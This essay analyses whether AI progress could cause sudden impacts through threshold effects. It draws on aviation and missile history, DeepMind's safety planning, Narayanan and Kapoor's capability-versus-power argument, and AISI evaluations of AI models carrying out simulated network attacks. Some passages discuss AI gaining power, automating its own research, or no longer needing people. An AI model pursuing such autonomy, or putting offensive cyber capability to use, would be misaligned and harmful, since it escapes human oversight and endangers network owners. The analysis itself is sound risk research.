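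The first transatlantic flight is a better example of an impact threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Planes gained both speed and range, and when one had enough range in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so years of improvement in speed shortened the crossing all at once.

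The intercontinental missile brought an even more sudden change, cutting the shortest time for delivering a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at around 7,000 knots to cross an ocean. The first one to do so was bound to be much faster than aeroplanes. Grace points out that someone who followed the speeds of rockets and planes could have predicted this.

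People can therefore sometimes foresee a sudden effect, but they have to know which requirement is holding the technology back and measure progress on it as well as on the ability they care about. That requirement might be range for an aeroplane, and reliability, memory or a regulator's permission for an AI system.

### Google DeepMind's case for smooth progress

Google DeepMind uses the historical record in its safety planning. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as developers add compute, data and research effort. This would let the company test its safeguards on existing systems and prepare for the next few generations, without having to prepare for a system of unlimited ability. Shah and colleagues expect surprises to be infrequent and mostly confined to narrow skills.

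Shah and colleagues base their reasoning on how large research efforts work. When thousands of people work on a valuable problem, they divide it into parts. If every part is necessary, the other parts still limit progress after a breakthrough in one. If the parts can replace one another, each breakthrough is a small share of the total. For example, if 100 parts contribute equally and one suddenly contributes ten times as much, the total rises by only 9 per cent. They also cite research in which forecasters predicted average benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in training compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points.

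Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most compelling argument for a future jump. Models might at some point reason coherently enough to gain many abilities at once. Asking a model to reason in writing, for instance, helps only above a certain scale. But average performance with this technique still improves smoothly, and other technologies also have thresholds but seldom jump. Shah and colleagues conclude that the impact of crossing a threshold is "likely to be minimal", meaning the impact on the general capability of AI systems rather than on the world.

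The history does not support quite so strong a conclusion. AI Impacts counted jumps but not thresholds, so nobody knows what share of thresholds led to a jump. Two of the ten jumps on its list, the transatlantic flight and the intercontinental missile, did come from thresholds. Shah and colleagues have good grounds to expect most breakthroughs to have small effects, but the one that removes the final bottleneck could be an exception. If every part of a technology is necessary, solving the last problem makes all the earlier progress useful at once. Aeroplane speed, for example, had been improving for years when range stopped being the obstacle.

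Their assumption ties progress to inputs, not dates, so it allows for changes that most people would call sudden. If AI systems took over AI research, the amount of research would increase greatly, and capability could jump within months while staying on trend relative to inputs. Shah and colleagues say there is a significant chance of such a jump in calendar time. They expect AI systems to do much of the safety work as well, so that each advance still gets enough attention. That may help inside an AI company, but legislatures and hospitals would still have to adapt at their usual speed. Progress can also seem sudden to people who did not see it develop, as a commenter on the LessWrong post suggests by asking whether progress in large ships was "continuous" from the perspective of the Aztecs.

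Shah and colleagues also worry that someone outside a company might find a cheap way to get much more out of a model that is already on sale. The effect of a different harness on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score suggests this worry is reasonable. Such a discovery could reach every user of a model within days, before the developer had tested the model's new abilities.

### Capability, power and the pace of adoption

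In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI capability will bring sudden impacts. They call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that outperforms people at a wide variety of tasks. The explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable arrival nor immediate effects. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators called it AGI and others saw only a marginal improvement.

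Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the environment. A model's power depends on what people connect it to and let it do. For example, a model that could run a power station has no power over one until somebody gives it the controls. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep AI under oversight however capable it becomes, and that businesses will usually have good reasons to do so.

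Some critics of the threshold argument expect the economic effects of machine intelligence to take decades, as they did with electricity and computing. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt their laws. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3 per cent, and it was remarkable for how long it lasted. As machines take over some tasks, people will move to others, so a system that outperforms people at today's jobs may not do so at the jobs that exist by the time employers have adopted it.

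The distinction between capability and power is useful, but competition could push people to give AI power even if they think it unwise. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a future in which human chief executives have to let AI make all their decisions because every rival does. Narayanan says we are "definitely headed for that world", though he expects it to take decades and is not sure it would be dangerous. If he is right, companies will find it harder over time to keep power from AI.

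Cotra also objects that the average pace of adoption is a poor guide to danger. How long AI takes to transform every job depends on the most cautious users, in fields such as medicine and law. She is worried about the first harmful use, and criminals can use AI without waiting for regulatory approval or staff training. Narayanan accepts that people may face massive risks long before AI has automated everything, and thinks the world is badly prepared for pandemics in particular. But he regards these as existing dangers, and is unsure how much AI adds to them.

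Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, because data collection, computing power and researchers' habit of following fashionable ideas all hold it back. But they concede that they could be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement might then bring "some discontinuities in impact" even if most of the economy adopted AI slowly. They therefore support early warning systems for such self-improvement.

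The AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggested in 2026 that people who predict a phase change should name the milestone they have in mind, instead of talking about AGI, and explain why it would matter. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion, and AI that can adapt as well as people can, which could cause massive and permanent job losses. She also lists AI that could do without people because it no longer needs them to supply its energy and chips. Her last example is AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

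This advice makes the dispute easier to settle, because each milestone can be checked with different evidence. Automated research is a feedback threshold, and a company could come close to it before outsiders noticed. Self-sufficiency would require machines to run mines, factories and power stations, which would be much harder to miss. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that AGI is too vague to act on hardly applies to milestones this specific.

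### Slow adoption and fast change in cyber-security

Adoption by American businesses fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of US firms using AI, measured by the same Census question, rose from about 18 to 22 per cent between November 2025 and July 2026. Over eight months, the top score on the Epoch index typically rises about nine points, nearly half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

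If the share of firms using AI kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use it by early 2031. That is slower than the models are improving, but it would still take years rather than decades. The larger economic effects could take longer, because they probably depend on firms reorganising their work around AI, which can happen long after they start using it.

AI's ability to carry out cyber-attacks has grown much faster. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing a little less than threefold a year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded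 both trends, although it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun. A separate study by Lyptus Research, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, so the faster pace is probably not just a result of how AISI tests models.

OpenAI's safety ratings also changed quickly. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability, as a precaution. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level. These are a company's judgements about its own products, so the interval is less informative than AISI's measurements. The ratings still had practical consequences, because OpenAI decided to restrict Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's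 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

That decision is a good example of a company keeping a model's power below its capability. It protects the public only as long as nobody releases a similar model without the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves stress that AI capabilities spread quickly between companies and countries, which suggests the protection may not last long.

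### When a machine can do the whole task

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how a gradual gain can have a sudden effect. The test used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. No earlier model had finished the whole attack, but Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts.

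AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. On easier, isolated tasks, it was not far ahead of its rivals. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that it solved more than 85 per cent of the challenges at one of the lower levels, and that other leading models did about as well. Its lead was larger on tasks that required many actions in a row.

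Automating the last steps matters so much because it removes the remaining human work. Suppose an attack takes a skilled person 20 hours, and AI gradually takes over the work. When AI does a share *s* of it, each expert can carry out 1/(1 − *s*) times as many attacks.

| Share of the work done by AI | Skilled hours needed per attack | Attacks per expert in 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100 |
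| 50% | 10 | 200 |
| 90% | 2 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 0 | no limit from human labour |

Automating the first half of the work doubles what an expert can do, while going from 90 to 99 per cent automation multiplies it by ten. The change is even more abrupt for people with no expertise. If they can't do the last 1 per cent themselves, an AI system that does the other 99 per cent is useless to them, but one that does everything lets almost anybody carry out an attack. A slight improvement in the system could therefore cause a jump in the number of possible attackers.

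The same arithmetic applies to legitimate work, but employers usually need more reliability than criminals do. A payroll system that succeeded three times in ten would be worthless, whereas an attacker with the same success rate would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In his exchange with Cotra, Narayanan makes the related point that AI agents work better when mistakes have minor consequences. This may explain how cyber risk can grow quickly while most firms are still deciding whether to use AI.

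Real attacks would be harder than the simulated one. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the test network had no security monitoring and no defenders. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to work. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks without human help.

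There was also some warning that a model would complete the attack. Models were already completing an average of 16 of its 32 steps, much as aeroplanes were flying further and further before one crossed the Atlantic. The average did not show how much harm a complete attack would do, because that depends on the defenders, who can use AI too. Narayanan told Cotra that he would accept that some level of AI capability is too dangerous to build if better AI shifted the balance towards attackers. To find out whether it does, he would like regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the one that the American defence research agency DARPA ran until 2016.
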